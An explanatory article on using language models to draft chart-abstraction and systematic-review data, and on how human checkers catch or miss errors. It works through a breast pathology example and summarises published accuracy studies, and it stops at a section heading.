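# Human review of machine-extracted data in medical research

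## How clinical documents become research data, and where people check it

Medical research depends on tables with a row for each patient or study and a column for each thing the analysis needs. Much of this data starts out as prose in pathology reports, clinic notes, scan reports and journal articles. Hospital researchers call turning that prose into table entries chart abstraction. People who write systematic reviews, which gather and often pool the published studies on one question, call it data extraction. Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, describe manual work as still the norm for disease registries and retrospective research. But a growing number of teams now have a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT, fill in the table first and then ask people to check the result.

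### One report, six fields

Here is a short pathology report, invented for illustration, on tissue that a surgeon removed from a patient with breast cancer:

> Left breast, wide local excision and sentinel node biopsy. Invasive ductal carcinoma, grade II, 18 mm in greatest dimension. Associated ductal carcinoma in situ; total extent of disease 31 mm. Margins clear, nearest 4 mm. Two sentinel nodes, one with a 3 mm metastasis. Oestrogen receptor positive. HER2 2+ on immunohistochemistry, in situ hybridisation to follow.

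Suppose a study needs six fields from the pathology report. A field is one item to fill in for one patient or one study. The pathology report is the source document, the text the values come from. The machine draft is the set of values that software proposes before anyone has checked them. For this pathology report, the draft might look as follows.

| Field | Permitted values | Machine draft | Value the report supports |
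|---|---|---|---|
| Size of invasive tumour (mm) | whole number, 1 to 200 | 31 | 18 |
| Grade | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Lymph nodes examined | whole number, 0 to 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Lymph nodes with tumour | no more than nodes examined | 1 | 1 |
| HER2 status | positive, negative, equivocal, not documented | equivocal | equivocal |
| Lymphovascular invasion | present, absent, not documented | absent | not documented |

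Two of the six values are wrong, though neither looks odd in the table. The 31 mm figure appears in the report, but it includes carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not yet grown into the surrounding tissue, and the study needs the size of the invasive part alone. The standard staging system has a cutoff at 20 mm, so the wrong figure moves this patient into a higher size category. The other error concerns lymphovascular invasion, which means tumour cells inside small blood or lymph vessels. The draft records it as absent, but the report doesn't mention it.

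### From document to dataset

The process starts with a schema, a written definition of every field's name, type and permitted values. In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) used the header row of a spreadsheet to generate a schema of 185 fields for ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue resembling the lining of the womb grows outside it. In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) took their fields from the reporting protocols of the College of American Pathologists. They kept a separate list for each of ten cancers because the permitted values for a field such as grade can differ between organs.

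A schema also has to specify what to enter when the document doesn't mention a feature. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026) used three values for 17 fields in hospital discharge summaries: "yes" where the note affirms the feature, "no" only where it explicitly negates it, and "not documented" where it is silent. If the last two were merged, nobody could later distinguish a pathologist who looked for vessel invasion and found none from one who wrote nothing about it. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews and sets standards for them, gives similar advice for published studies. Its handbook chapter *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024) tells review authors to avoid questions that an extractor can leave blank and to offer "not reported" and "cannot tell" as answers. It also advises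 asking what the article reported rather than what happened in the study, since the two can differ.

Next, software sends the model the source text, the schema and some instructions. With real patients, there is usually a selection step first. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) worked with registry data in which the median patient had 202 clinical reports. They sent the models only five types of report, from a window around the date of diagnosis. A value that appears only in an unselected document cannot reach the draft. The instructions can also ask for evidence. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues (2026) used one fixed prompt to have a model collect pain scores from radiotherapy notes. They instructed it to return "Not documented" for absent or ambiguous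 values and to support every other value with a snippet of the note.

An ordinary program then applies rules to the draft. The validator in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) checks that the expected fields are present and that their types, code formats, permitted options and numerical ranges are correct. When it finds a fault, it sends a repair request to the same model, which tries again up to three times. The paper proposes sending records that still fail to a human reviewer. In the breast cancer example, the model might first return "II" for grade, fail the rule that requires a digit, and return "2" on the next attempt. Rules can also compare fields, so a validator could reject a draft with three positive nodes out of two examined. But both wrong values in the example would pass, because 31 is a whole number between 1 and 200 and "absent" is a permitted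 option.

A reviewer opens the machine's draft beside the source document, confirms or changes values, and signs the record off. In some projects the reviewer checks every field. Others use triage, a rule for selecting which fields or records a person must check. Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *EndoExtract*, watched two research assistants extract data without a machine draft. Each had the PDF on one half of the screen and a spreadsheet on the other, highlighted important passages by hand, typed in the values and kept a log of what they had verified. A participant who tried the group's LLM tool in a later workshop described the job as "checking and correcting" instead of entering data from scratch.

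Once review is finished, the team closes the dataset and begins the analysis. A well-run project keeps an audit trail, a protected record of who or what entered or changed each value, when and why. Few people look at individual values after the dataset is closed. Li and colleagues warn in their Cochrane chapter that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely detect extraction errors. The reviewer who compares the draft with the source document is therefore one of the last people likely to catch them.

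### Patient records and published studies

This work happens in two settings that use mostly the same terms but otherwise have little in common. One is the patient record. Cancer registries are the largest organised example. Hospitals in the United States must by law report their cancer cases to them, and *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports* gives the total as more than 1.9 million new cases a year. Registrars, who hold a professional certificate (the current title is Oncology Data Specialist), read the charts and code what they find according to a national manual. According to Fuchs and colleagues, local registrars process hundreds of cases a year at several hours each, and research-ready data can take up to three years to become available from the central state registry.

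Companies and hospitals also build research databases from routine records to study how treatments perform outside trials, a field called real-world evidence. For the oncology database behind *Replication of Real-World Evidence in Oncology Using Electronic Health Record Data*, oncology nurses or tumour registrars abstract the records, and oncology clinicians oversee their work. In trial prescreening, staff search records for patients who may meet a trial's entry criteria before anyone approaches them. Research assistants and study coordinators commonly share this work. In *Contributions to early HIV diagnosis among patients linked to care*, a chart study rather than a trial, three assistants judged whether each patient qualified, and the coordinator confirmed every decision until the assistants were competent.

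Whether a value is correct can depend on how the data will be used. Fuchs and colleagues point out that a registrar must record one exact date of diagnosis, whereas someone recruiting for a trial mostly cares about the general timeframe. An extracted date that is three weeks off is an error in the registry but may be good enough for prescreening.

Smaller hospital studies use reviewers the team can train. Nine master's students in medicine and nursing abstracted the charts for *The impact of neighborhood deprivation on patients’ unscheduled out-of-hours healthcare seeking behavior*. For *Extended-release Injectable Buprenorphine Initiation in the Emergency Department*, three research assistants practised on batches of five records, and each had to complete a batch with no discrepancies before continuing. *The Adult Changes in Thought (ACT) Medical Records Abstraction Project* has a formal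 version of this test, in which a certified colleague abstracts a new abstractor's charts again, and the new abstractor qualifies after three consecutive charts with at least 93% agreement. These tests are sensible, but they measure how well someone fills in an empty form, and passing them doesn't prove that the person would notice an error in a completed one, such as 31 where it should say 18.

Data are also extracted from published studies. The source documents are mostly journal articles, sometimes several for one trial, and the fields include the number of participants randomised, the dose, and the mean and standard deviation of an outcome in each group. The likely mistakes resemble those with the pathology report. For example, an article may correctly report 212 people randomised, 204 treated and 198 analysed, but only the first number belongs in the field for participants randomised.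 The extractors are usually the review's own authors, and Li and colleagues in the Cochrane handbook prefer a pair from complementary disciplines, such as a methodologist and a topic specialist.

Machine drafts are also used in this setting. *Beyond Mechanical Load*, a review of tendon injuries in sport, used an LLM to help lay out its extraction tables. Two reviewers then checked every entry against the original papers, and a third helped settle differences. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes* used first-draft extractions from Elicit, a commercial research platform. Elicit selects the underlying model for each task, so the authors could not control which model drafted which values.

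Anyone with access to the journals can repeat an extraction from published articles. Patient records are confidential, so an outsider who doubts a value in a registry can rarely see the note it came from. A patient's chart can also run to hundreds of documents written by many people. For these reasons, evidence about reviewers in one setting may not apply to the other.

### What language models changed

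Software for reading medical text is much older than LLMs. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) describes earlier tools as needing large labelled training sets, in which people had already marked the right answers, and often not being accurate enough even then. An LLM can work from a written description of the field. Fuchs and colleagues gave their models each registry item's definition and allowed values, along with the official coding instructions, but no worked examples. They note that many health systems lack the staff to label training data for every item a registry requires. Adding a seventh field to the breast cancer study now takes a sentence or two of description. Because drafts take much less work to produce than they used to, more material is waiting for a human check.

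LLMs also changed the form of the output. Li and colleagues wrote in the Cochrane handbook, in a chapter last updated in October 2019, that most of the tools then available for systematic reviews highlighted sentences that might contain the data and left a person to write down the value. An LLM writes the value itself. Developers can also force its output to fit the schema. OpenAI promises in its *Structured Outputs* documentation that no required field will be missing and no invalid option will appear, unless the model refuses to answer or runs out of space. This promise covers only the format. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), who work for a software vendor, give the example of a source that supports "country music artist" and an output that reads "American country music artist", which passes every format check. A reviewer therefore receives a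 complete, tidy table even when values in it are wrong.

### Ways of checking, and how to tell whether they work

In verification, a person checks a value already filled in against the source document. In independent double extraction, two people fill in the same fields without seeing each other's values, then resolve the differences. Both methods were common in systematic reviews long before LLMs. Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies* makes independent extraction by at least two people mandatory for outcome data and highly desirable for descriptions of the studies.

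Independent double extraction and verification expose errors differently. If one extractor records a tumour size as 31 and the other as 18, the disagreement reveals the error, but if both make the same mistake, it stays hidden. In verification, the reviewer sees only one value and has to read the report closely enough to notice that it is wrong. A model can replace one of the two extractors, but the two extractions are independent only if the person fills in the fields before seeing the model's draft.

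In adjudication, a further person decides which of two differing values is right. The Cochrane chapter by Li and colleagues recommends that the extractors first discuss the disagreement, since most disagreements come from a slip by one of them, and that a third person arbitrate in the rarer cases where discussion fails. Gartlehner describes a more elaborate scheme for comparing human-led with AI-assisted extraction from published studies. One adjudicator checked the articles and decided which team had erred, another reviewed every discrepancy, and a third resolved differences between those two. The adjudicators could also find that neither team was wrong, because some field definitions were too vague to yield one answer. If the breast cancer study had asked only for "tumour size", both 18 and 31 would be defensible.

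The concern specific to machine drafts is over-trust, which psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer accepts a wrong machine value that they would have got right unaided, or misses something because the machine did not show it. A student who leaves an incorrect 31 in place may have trusted the draft too much, or may not know the difference between invasive and in situ disease and would have entered 31 on an empty form too. The finished table is the same either way, so only a comparison with unaided work can distinguish the two causes. They need different remedies, because training in breast pathology helps with the lack of knowledge but may do little for over-trust.

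A human check does not always make the data more accurate. Suppose a reviewer goes through the six fields, corrects 31 to 18, overlooks the "absent", and misreads the borderline HER2 result of 2+, changing "equivocal" to "positive". The detection rate, the share of wrong values in the draft that the reviewer notices and corrects, is one in two. There is also one false correction, a right value that the reviewer changed to a wrong one. The residual error, the share of fields still wrong after review, is two in six, the same as before. The log would contain two edits, and the reviewer would appear careful. To find out that the review had not reduced the error, the study team would have to compare the table with a reference standard, both before and after the review. A reference standard is a set of values, usually set by several experts, that the team treats as true when it scores accuracy.

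## Errors in machine-extracted data and how visible they are

Two machine drafts with the same number of wrong values can differ greatly in how hard they are to review. A program can catch some errors without access to the source document. Others become obvious once a reviewer compares the value with the document. Reviewers can miss the hardest errors even after that comparison, because noticing them takes medical knowledge or a search for something missing.

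### What it takes to notice an error

In the breast cancer report, the invasive tumour measures 18 mm. If the model converted this to centimetres and returned 1.8, the rule requiring a whole number would reject it. A rule can also catch an impossible date, such as an operation dated after the pathology report on the tissue it removed. It can catch a measurement the model failed to split, such as "18 x 14 x 11" in a cell meant for one number. But if the model converted a 20 mm tumour to centimetres and returned 2, the value would pass, as would the 31.

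Suppose the draft gives the tumour size as 4. The rules accept it, but 4 mm is the distance to the nearest margin, and anyone who finds the figure in the report will see the word "margins" in the same sentence. Similar mistakes can happen in many ways with published trials. A model can put a number from the placebo column into the treatment group, or shift a table's values down by one row. Spotting these mistakes takes patience but no clinical training. People make them too. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates*, point out that a plausible but wrong value from a patient's chart can be found only by going back to the record.

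The two errors in the example draft are harder to notice. A reviewer who searches the report for "31" will find "31 mm", so the comparison seems to confirm the wrong value. To correct it, the reviewer has to know that in situ disease doesn't count towards invasive size. The report never mentions lymphovascular invasion, and the reviewer has to read all of it to be sure of that.

Medical history and negation cause similar errors. If the report began with "previous grade III carcinoma, right breast, 2015" and the draft recorded grade 3, the value would match the text but describe the earlier cancer instead of the current one. A careless reader or a model could also read "no convincing lymphovascular invasion" and record the feature as present, because the phrase names it.

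When a draft says "not documented" for something the document does contain, the reviewer has no value to compare and no passage to check. The reviewer can easily correct this omission in a six-line report, but not in a chart with 200 documents. Omissions are also common. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, ran three 2024 models on 36 sepsis studies. Missing values made up 73% to 93% of the errors in outcome data, depending on the model, while invented values made up 10% or less.

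### Small local models on ultrasound reports

In January 2026, Li and colleagues published an endometriosis ultrasound study that shows how errors spread across a large schema. They ran three models on 49 reports from a Canadian clinic, using a personal computer with a single graphics card, so no report had to leave the premises. Each model filled in the same 185 fields. A research assistant also extracted the data by hand, and the team scored the models and the assistant against values that an expert sonographer had annotated and the team had double-checked.

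The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, got 86.0% of fields right on average. Llama 3 8B scored 80.5% and Mistral 7B 78.9%. The research assistant scored 98.4%. In a record of 185 fields, that is about 26 errors for the best model and three for the assistant.

These models are small. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numerical settings a model learns in training. The leading commercial models are thought to be many times larger, so these scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do. The scores still matter to hospitals that cannot send records to an outside service.

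| Type of field | Fields in the schema | Accuracy of gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 97.3% |
| Numeric | 6 | 92.7% |
| Free text | 19 | 80.0% |
| Category | 157 | 77.3% |

The model did best on dates and numbers, where rules are most useful. Its errors there were mostly omissions and measurements it had not fully split. In the text and category fields, it also had trouble with negation and with matching a clinician's wording to the schema's terms. The research assistant rarely misread a clinical finding. A typical human error was to read a nodule's three dimensions correctly but not enter them in three separate fields, which a program could flag. The model's errors were concentrated in the text and category fields, where a reviewer would have the most difficulty seeing them.

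The ranking of the field types is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. Weighted by the number of fields, the four percentages average about 78%, well short of the 86% reported overall, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The listed types add up to 184 fields, one short of the total. The team also scored some fields leniently by treating "0" and "NA" as the same answer, so a model that confused "absent" with "not documented" would have lost no marks there.

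Average accuracy also doesn't show how poorly a model does on its worst reports. The best model's accuracy varied the most between reports, with a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points. On a few reports it fell below 65%, which means at least 65 wrong fields for a single patient. Li and colleagues found two causes: unusual formatting, which caused errors in many fields at once, and large numbers of negated or conditional findings, which made mistakes build up steadily. They worry that a reviewer who is used to occasional errors may not notice when a third of a record is wrong.

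When researchers told the model which seven fields mattered most clinically, average accuracy rose from 87.0% to 88.8%, a change the team considered too small and unstable to rely on.

### Other tasks and stronger models

The same gpt-oss-20b did much better on another set of patient records. Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, gave 12 models ten yes/no questions about each of 100 clinic notes. The patients had interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. gpt-oss-20b answered 97.0% of the questions correctly. Three lung specialists averaged 96.2%, but they were scored against their own consensus, which probably raised their average. When gpt-oss-20b had to choose between categories of lung disease, its accuracy fell to 88.0%.

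The yes/no questions came with explicit rules about what counted as a yes. A physician had refined these rules on ten other notes until GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, made no mistakes on those notes. The category question didn't go through this process. The model was the same, so much of the difference between 86% on the ultrasound reports and 97% here probably comes from the questions and the notes.

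One yes/no question remained difficult. Most models were right only 80% to 90% of the time about whether the patient's respiratory symptoms had worsened. Chen and colleagues found notes that recorded an increased cough in the history section but "clinically stable" in the assessment, often because someone had carried text forward from an earlier visit. The physicians also disagreed more on this question. With notes like these, a reviewer who checks only one passage can find support for either answer, depending on the passage.

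*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models that were near the frontier at the start of that year. The models extracted 48 fields from each of eight published studies on children and adolescents who needed a second operation to rebuild a knee ligament. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were both fully correct on 315 of the 384 values, or 82%.

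According to the abstract, at least one of the two models was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but the paper's breakdowns by study and by topic each add up to 339 (88.3%). A reviewer with both drafts would find no fully correct answer for 19 fields if the abstract is right, or for 45 if the breakdowns are.

Most of the shortfalls were missing details, such as a mean without its range, and the grading was strict. In the more serious errors, the models confused the first operation with the second, listing a surgical technique or a method of fixing the graft from one under the other. Such details do appear in the paper, so the reviewer has to check which operation they describe. Both models were fully correct on all the fields that identified the study, but on only 69% of those about the second operation. In 15 fields both models were wrong and in another 28 both were incomplete, so a second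 model's draft doesn't expose every error in the first. The sample is small, and the resident who finalised the reference values also graded the models' output.

The largest set of results from patient records comes from Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*. They turned 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables, using rules for the simplest sections and two of Google's lighter models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for the rest. Three doctors then compared a sample of the extractions with the original summaries, making 13,744 judgements. Accuracy was highest for allergies (99.8%) and lowest for important test results (92.2%), followed by past medical history and physical examination (both 95.2%). The doctors also agreed with each other least on those last three sections, which suggests that the text there is hard for people as well.

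These scores are high, but the doctors saw the machine's value beside the source while they judged it. Any error they overlooked counted as a correct value, so the true number of errors could be higher than the number they noticed.

Strong models still have trouble with meaning that depends on context. *Clinical Intent Extraction* (2026) tested how well models find requests in clinical notes, such as for a test or a treatment. Every model identified the type of request correctly in 94% to 97% of the cases it found, but the models were much worse at telling how firm the request was, for example whether the clinician had proposed something or ordered it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this right only 75% of the time. Smaller models show a similar weakness. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) traced most of the remaining errors on dental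 records to cases that needed interpretation, and few to explicit terms the models had missed. Splitting the notes into sentences made the problem worse, because the words that settled the meaning could be in the next sentence.

A high accuracy score may also come largely from empty fields. If 150 of 185 fields are empty, a program that writes "not documented" in every field scores 81%. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on handwritten forms. GPT-5.4 had the highest median accuracy, 89%, when empty fields were counted, but the paper treats accuracy without them as the more meaningful measure.

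### Why a check of one run does not certify the next

In 2024, Gartlehner presented a proof-of-concept in which Claude 2, a model Anthropic has long since replaced, extracted 16 items from each of ten published trial reports. It got 96.3% of the 160 items right. Four of the six errors were missed values and one was a rounding error. In the sixth, a serious error, the model gave the wrong dosing and made up data for a treatment group. Only three of the 160 items were truly missing from the papers, so the experiment was a weak test of how often the model invents a value when the paper doesn't report one.

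Four weeks later, the researchers ran the same prompts on the same papers. The error rate fell only slightly, from 3.7% (six errors) to 3.1% (five errors), but with one exception, the errors were in different variables.

Suppose a reviewer had checked the first draft and corrected all six errors, and the team then added a field, ran the model again and used the new draft for everything. The error rate would be about what they expected, but four of the five errors would be in fields where the reviewer had already confirmed a correct value. Measuring one run can give a fair estimate of how many errors the next will contain, but not of which fields they will be in.

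An LLM can give different answers to the same question because it builds each answer piece by piece, choosing among several likely continuations at each step. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. Chen and colleagues ran every yes/no question ten times. Models with the temperature set to zero gave nearly the same answers each time. The reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, ran at a temperature of one, and their agreement between runs ranged from 93% to 100%.

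Low temperature is therefore useful, but a perfectly repeatable model can repeat the same mistake. The model can also change. Chen and colleagues used OpenAI models through their hospital's gateway, and the responses did not include the model version. A team in that position could keep every setting the same and still get its second draft from a different model.

When models extract data from trials repeatedly, outcome data can vary much more between runs than answers to yes/no questions. Oami and colleagues ran their extraction three times through the models' public web pages, where they could not control the settings. For background items such as study design, the outputs were consistent between 76% and 91% of the time. For outcomes such as deaths, consistency was only 45% for ChatGPT-4o and 66% for Claude 3 Sonnet, the most consistent of the three models. These were 2024 models, and newer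 ones may do better, but outcomes are the values that go into a meta-analysis, which statistically pools results from several studies.

Schwethelm and colleagues froze their pipeline before the doctors began the final validation. A team that reviews every value can similarly save the draft the reviewer saw and treat the output of any rerun as a new draft. A program can then list the values that changed between drafts. If the source documents and field definitions are still the same, a person needs to check only those values.

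### How often people get it wrong

People who extract data without a machine draft also make many mistakes. For patient records, the broadest estimate comes from *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023), which pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. Manual chart abstraction had an average error rate of 6.57% of fields, with a range from 0.7% to almost 28%. The rate was 0.29% when one person typed data into a database and 0.14% when two people did so independently. Most abstraction errors evidently come from finding and interpreting information in the chart rather than typing it.

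Those papers are old, and a well-run project can do better. A 2022 study by Garza and colleagues examined the abstraction of charts for newborns with opioid withdrawal at 30 American hospital sites. Abstractors had formal training, and at regular intervals a colleague re-abstracted some of their charts without seeing the original values. The team found 573 true errors in 215 re-abstracted charts, which was about 1.2% of all fields and 3.0% of the fields that contained a value. The error rate fell by roughly half a percentage point with each round of checks. These figures would not include errors that both abstractors made.

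*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compared an LLM's output with data that staff had routinely entered from radiotherapy notes. The two matched on 83.8% of values in the test set, but a manual review found that about 7.5% of the staff-entered test data were wrong. Some of the model's apparent errors were therefore probably errors in the human data, a common problem with reference standards.

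For published studies, the human error rates look higher, though researchers have measured them in ways that are hard to compare. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, gathered the evidence available at the time:

- Carroll and colleagues compared reviews that covered the same eight studies, using their own as the reference. Error rates ranged from 8% to 42%, depending on the outcome and the review.
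- Horton and colleagues found error rates of about a quarter, with little difference between novices and people with years of experience.
- Gøtzsche and colleagues repeated the extraction for two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, at least one of the two trials had an error large enough to shift its result noticeably.
- Jones and colleagues found errors in half of the reviews they checked. These changed the pooled results but, according to the authors, none of the conclusions.

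The 63% figure is the share of meta-analyses with at least one extraction error, although Gartlehner's slides give it as the share of studies. An error in one trial out of two was enough for a meta-analysis to count. The figure therefore can't be compared with a model's error rate of 3.7%, which is measured per field.

The Claude 2 experiment comes close to a fairer comparison, in which people and the model extract the same fields from the same papers. The researchers had taken extra care over the manual extraction they used as the reference standard, but the model's output still led them to 21 minor errors in the 160 human values. The model made six errors. In one of the human errors, the standard deviation for how long patients had been ill was apparently entered as 1.1 instead of the paper's 11.1, a missing digit that anyone comparing the two numbers could have seen.

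## Checking a machine draft compared with extracting twice

In the Claude 2 experiment, comparing the people's values with the model's exposed errors in both. A team with a machine draft and one or two people available can use them in several ways, which differ mainly in whether a person sees the machine's value before deciding on the correct value.

### Three arrangements

Take the breast cancer report again, with its invasive tumour of 18 mm and a draft that gives 31.

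In verification, the reviewer starts from the completed draft and sees each value, such as "31" for the tumour size, before forming a view on it. This is still true when there is a second reviewer. The two people who checked the tables for *Beyond Mechanical Load* both started from the same LLM-assisted tables.

In separate extraction, the machine replaces one of the two independent extractors, and the human extractor works without seeing the machine's values. A program then lists the fields where the two forms differ, and an adjudicator goes back to the report to settle each one. Fields where the forms match never reach the adjudicator. The adjudicator sees both values, although the team can hide which one came from the machine.

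A team can also have two people extract the data independently and settle their differences before comparing their agreed table with the machine's. They then recheck any field where the two tables differ. Because they see the machine's values only at this stage, those values can't influence their first reading, though the two people may be inclined to defend that reading.

| Arrangement | Full extractions by people | Who sees the machine's value before forming a view | Errors that stay hidden |
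|---|---|---|---|
| Verification of the machine draft | none | the reviewer, on every field | draft errors the reviewer doesn't notice |
| Separate extraction and adjudication | one | only the adjudicator, where the values differ | errors the person and the machine share |
| Two people, then the machine as an extra check | two | nobody | errors the agreed table and the machine share |

### How many errors verification leaves

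Let *e* be the share of fields that are wrong in the draft and *d* the detection rate. Let *f* be the false-correction rate, the share of right values that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. After review, the table contains the wrong values the reviewer missed, which are *e*(1 − *d*) of all fields, and the right values the reviewer spoiled, which are (1 − *e*)*f*. The residual error *r* is the sum:

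*r* = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Here are two invented cases with 1,000 fields each.

| | Weaker draft | Better draft |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review (*e*) | 80 (8%) | 20 (2%) |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 75% | 40% |
| Wrong values corrected | 60 | 8 |
| Wrong values missed | 20 | 12 |
| Right values spoiled (*f* = 1%) | about 9 | about 10 |
| Wrong after review | about 29 | about 22 |

Review removes almost two thirds of the errors from the weaker draft. In the better draft, the reviewer corrects eight values but changes about ten correct ones to wrong ones, which leaves the draft slightly worse than before.

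Review lowers the error rate only when *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With a false-correction rate of 1%, a reviewer needs to catch only about 12% of the errors in the weaker draft to lower its error rate, but 49% of those in the better draft. At the same false-correction rate, if fewer than about 1% of a draft's values are wrong, even a reviewer who catches every error will introduce more errors than they remove.

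These results depend heavily on *f*. Suppose the reviewer of the better draft changes a value only after finding a passage that contradicts it, and so spoils only one correct value in a thousand. About 13 errors then remain instead of 22, and the review is worth doing. The formula also counts every error equally, but a team might accept ten spoiled values in minor fields in return for eight corrections to the main outcome.

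I assumed a lower detection rate for the better draft.

People may well catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare; the evidence is discussed in a later section. Measuring *d* in a real project requires a reference standard or deliberately planted errors, also discussed later.

### Why separate extraction needs different mistakes

Suppose the machine again gets 80 of 1,000 fields wrong, and a person working from an empty form gets 60 wrong. If the errors fell at random, both would be wrong on about five fields. Assume they enter the same wrong value in those fields, so nobody notices. The other 130 errors (75 by the machine and 55 by the person) appear as disagreements. An adjudicator who decides 95% of those correctly leaves six or seven errors, for a total of about 12, compared with 29 after verification of the same draft.

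But a vague field definition or a contradictory note can mislead both the person and the machine. If they record the same 40 wrong values, only 60 disagreements reach the adjudicator, who gets about three wrong, so the final table has about 43 errors. That is more than verification leaves, and it takes more work. If the machine also made all 60 of the person's errors, the final table would have about 61, no better than if the person had worked alone.

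The same reasoning applies when a machine is used as an extra check on two people's work. Suppose their agreed table has 30 errors, ten of which the machine also makes. Comparing the table with the machine's output flags 90 fields, 20 where only the people are wrong and 70 where only the machine is. Fewer than a quarter of the flags reveal a human error, and at each of the others a reviewer could replace a correct value with a wrong one.

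Some evidence from published studies suggests that people and machines leave out different things. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit's output on seven variables in each of 20 trials with summaries that trained reviewers had written for a nursing website. In 29.3% of the comparisons, Elicit supplied correct information that the reviewers had omitted. In 45.7%, it lacked something important that the reviewers had included. The values conflicted in only 4.3%.

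This looks promising for separate extraction, but the comparison was mostly about the level of detail, and Bianchi and colleagues question whether the additional information was always needed. Elicit gave more detail than the reviewers on study design in all 20 trials, but its account of the intervention's effects was less complete than theirs in 19. An adjudicator would therefore have gained little from Elicit on the results, which matter most to a meta-analysis.

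### Verified machine drafts in six systematic reviews

The largest comparison covered here of verified machine drafts with human-only work also concerns published studies. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues ran the comparison inside six systematic reviews already under way (*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, 2025), on topics ranging from nerve blocks for pain after heart and chest surgery to support for bereaved people.

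Two teams worked in parallel on each included study. On the human-only team, one person extracted the data and another checked them. On the AI-assisted team, Claude extracted the data using prompts the team had written, and a person checked the result. Adjudicators settled the discrepancies in the three steps described earlier, without knowing which team had produced which table. They also graded each error by severity, counting it as major if it could lead to wrong conclusions if uncorrected.

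The human-only team therefore used verification too. The study compared a machine draft with a human draft, each checked by one person, so it can't show whether a verified machine draft matches the work of two independent extractors.

The reviews supplied 9,341 data elements from 63 studies. The accuracy and major-error figures below come from the published abstract, and the remaining rows come from Gartlehner's March 2025 slides.

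| | Machine draft, checked by a person | Human draft, checked by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data assigned to the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The AI-assisted team was slightly more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 90.4% to 91.6%, compared with 88.3% to 89.6% for the human-only team. These intervals are probably too narrow. They are about as wide as they would be if all 9,341 elements were independent, but over a third of the elements came from seven studies in one review. The intervals for major errors overlap, so the study gives no good reason to prefer either method on that measure.

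Error rates seem to have depended more on the review topic than on the method. Gartlehner presented preliminary results for two of the reviews in October 2024. In one, the error rate was 6.5% for human-only extraction and 5.5% for AI-assisted extraction. In the other, which covered care for bereaved people, the rates were 15.4% and 13.6%, though the AI-assisted team had a slightly higher rate of major errors (3.9% against 3.4%).

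The AI-assisted team saved a median of 41 minutes per study, but it did not save time on every topic. The median time fell from 113 minutes to 45 in the review of tobacco use among young people, but rose from 60 to 85 in the nerve block review. Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently.

Human checking probably takes most of the remaining time. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, which also dealt with published studies, each extraction took less than 14 minutes including human review, 22 minutes less than extraction by people. The model took about 27 seconds. A faster model would hardly change the total, so a team that wants to save much more time has to check fewer values or check them less carefully.

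### What the six reviews don't reveal about the checkers

The measures Gartlehner and colleagues list in their abstract describe the finished tables, not how often a checker let a wrong value from Claude through. If the checkers introduced no new errors, a final error rate of 9.0% could mean that Claude's drafts were wrong in 12% of fields and the checkers caught a quarter of the errors, or that the drafts were wrong in 30% and the checkers caught 70%. The human check would have contributed far more in the second case.

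About 75 values (0.8%) in the machine-drafted table had no basis in the article and were still there after a person had checked the table against the source. Most of them presumably came from Claude. The human-only team's table had about 47 such values, so people also enter unsupported values and miss those entered by others.

The true error rates may be higher for both teams. Their tables agreed on 77.2% of the elements, and the adjudicators' task was to check the articles where the tables differed. If both teams had entered the same wrong value, it would probably have counted as correct. Separate extraction also misses errors that both extractors make.

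The models were Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2023 and 2024 and has since replaced. Current models would probably make fewer errors in the draft, but the finished table would improve less if the checkers then caught a smaller share of those errors.

### How well two people do

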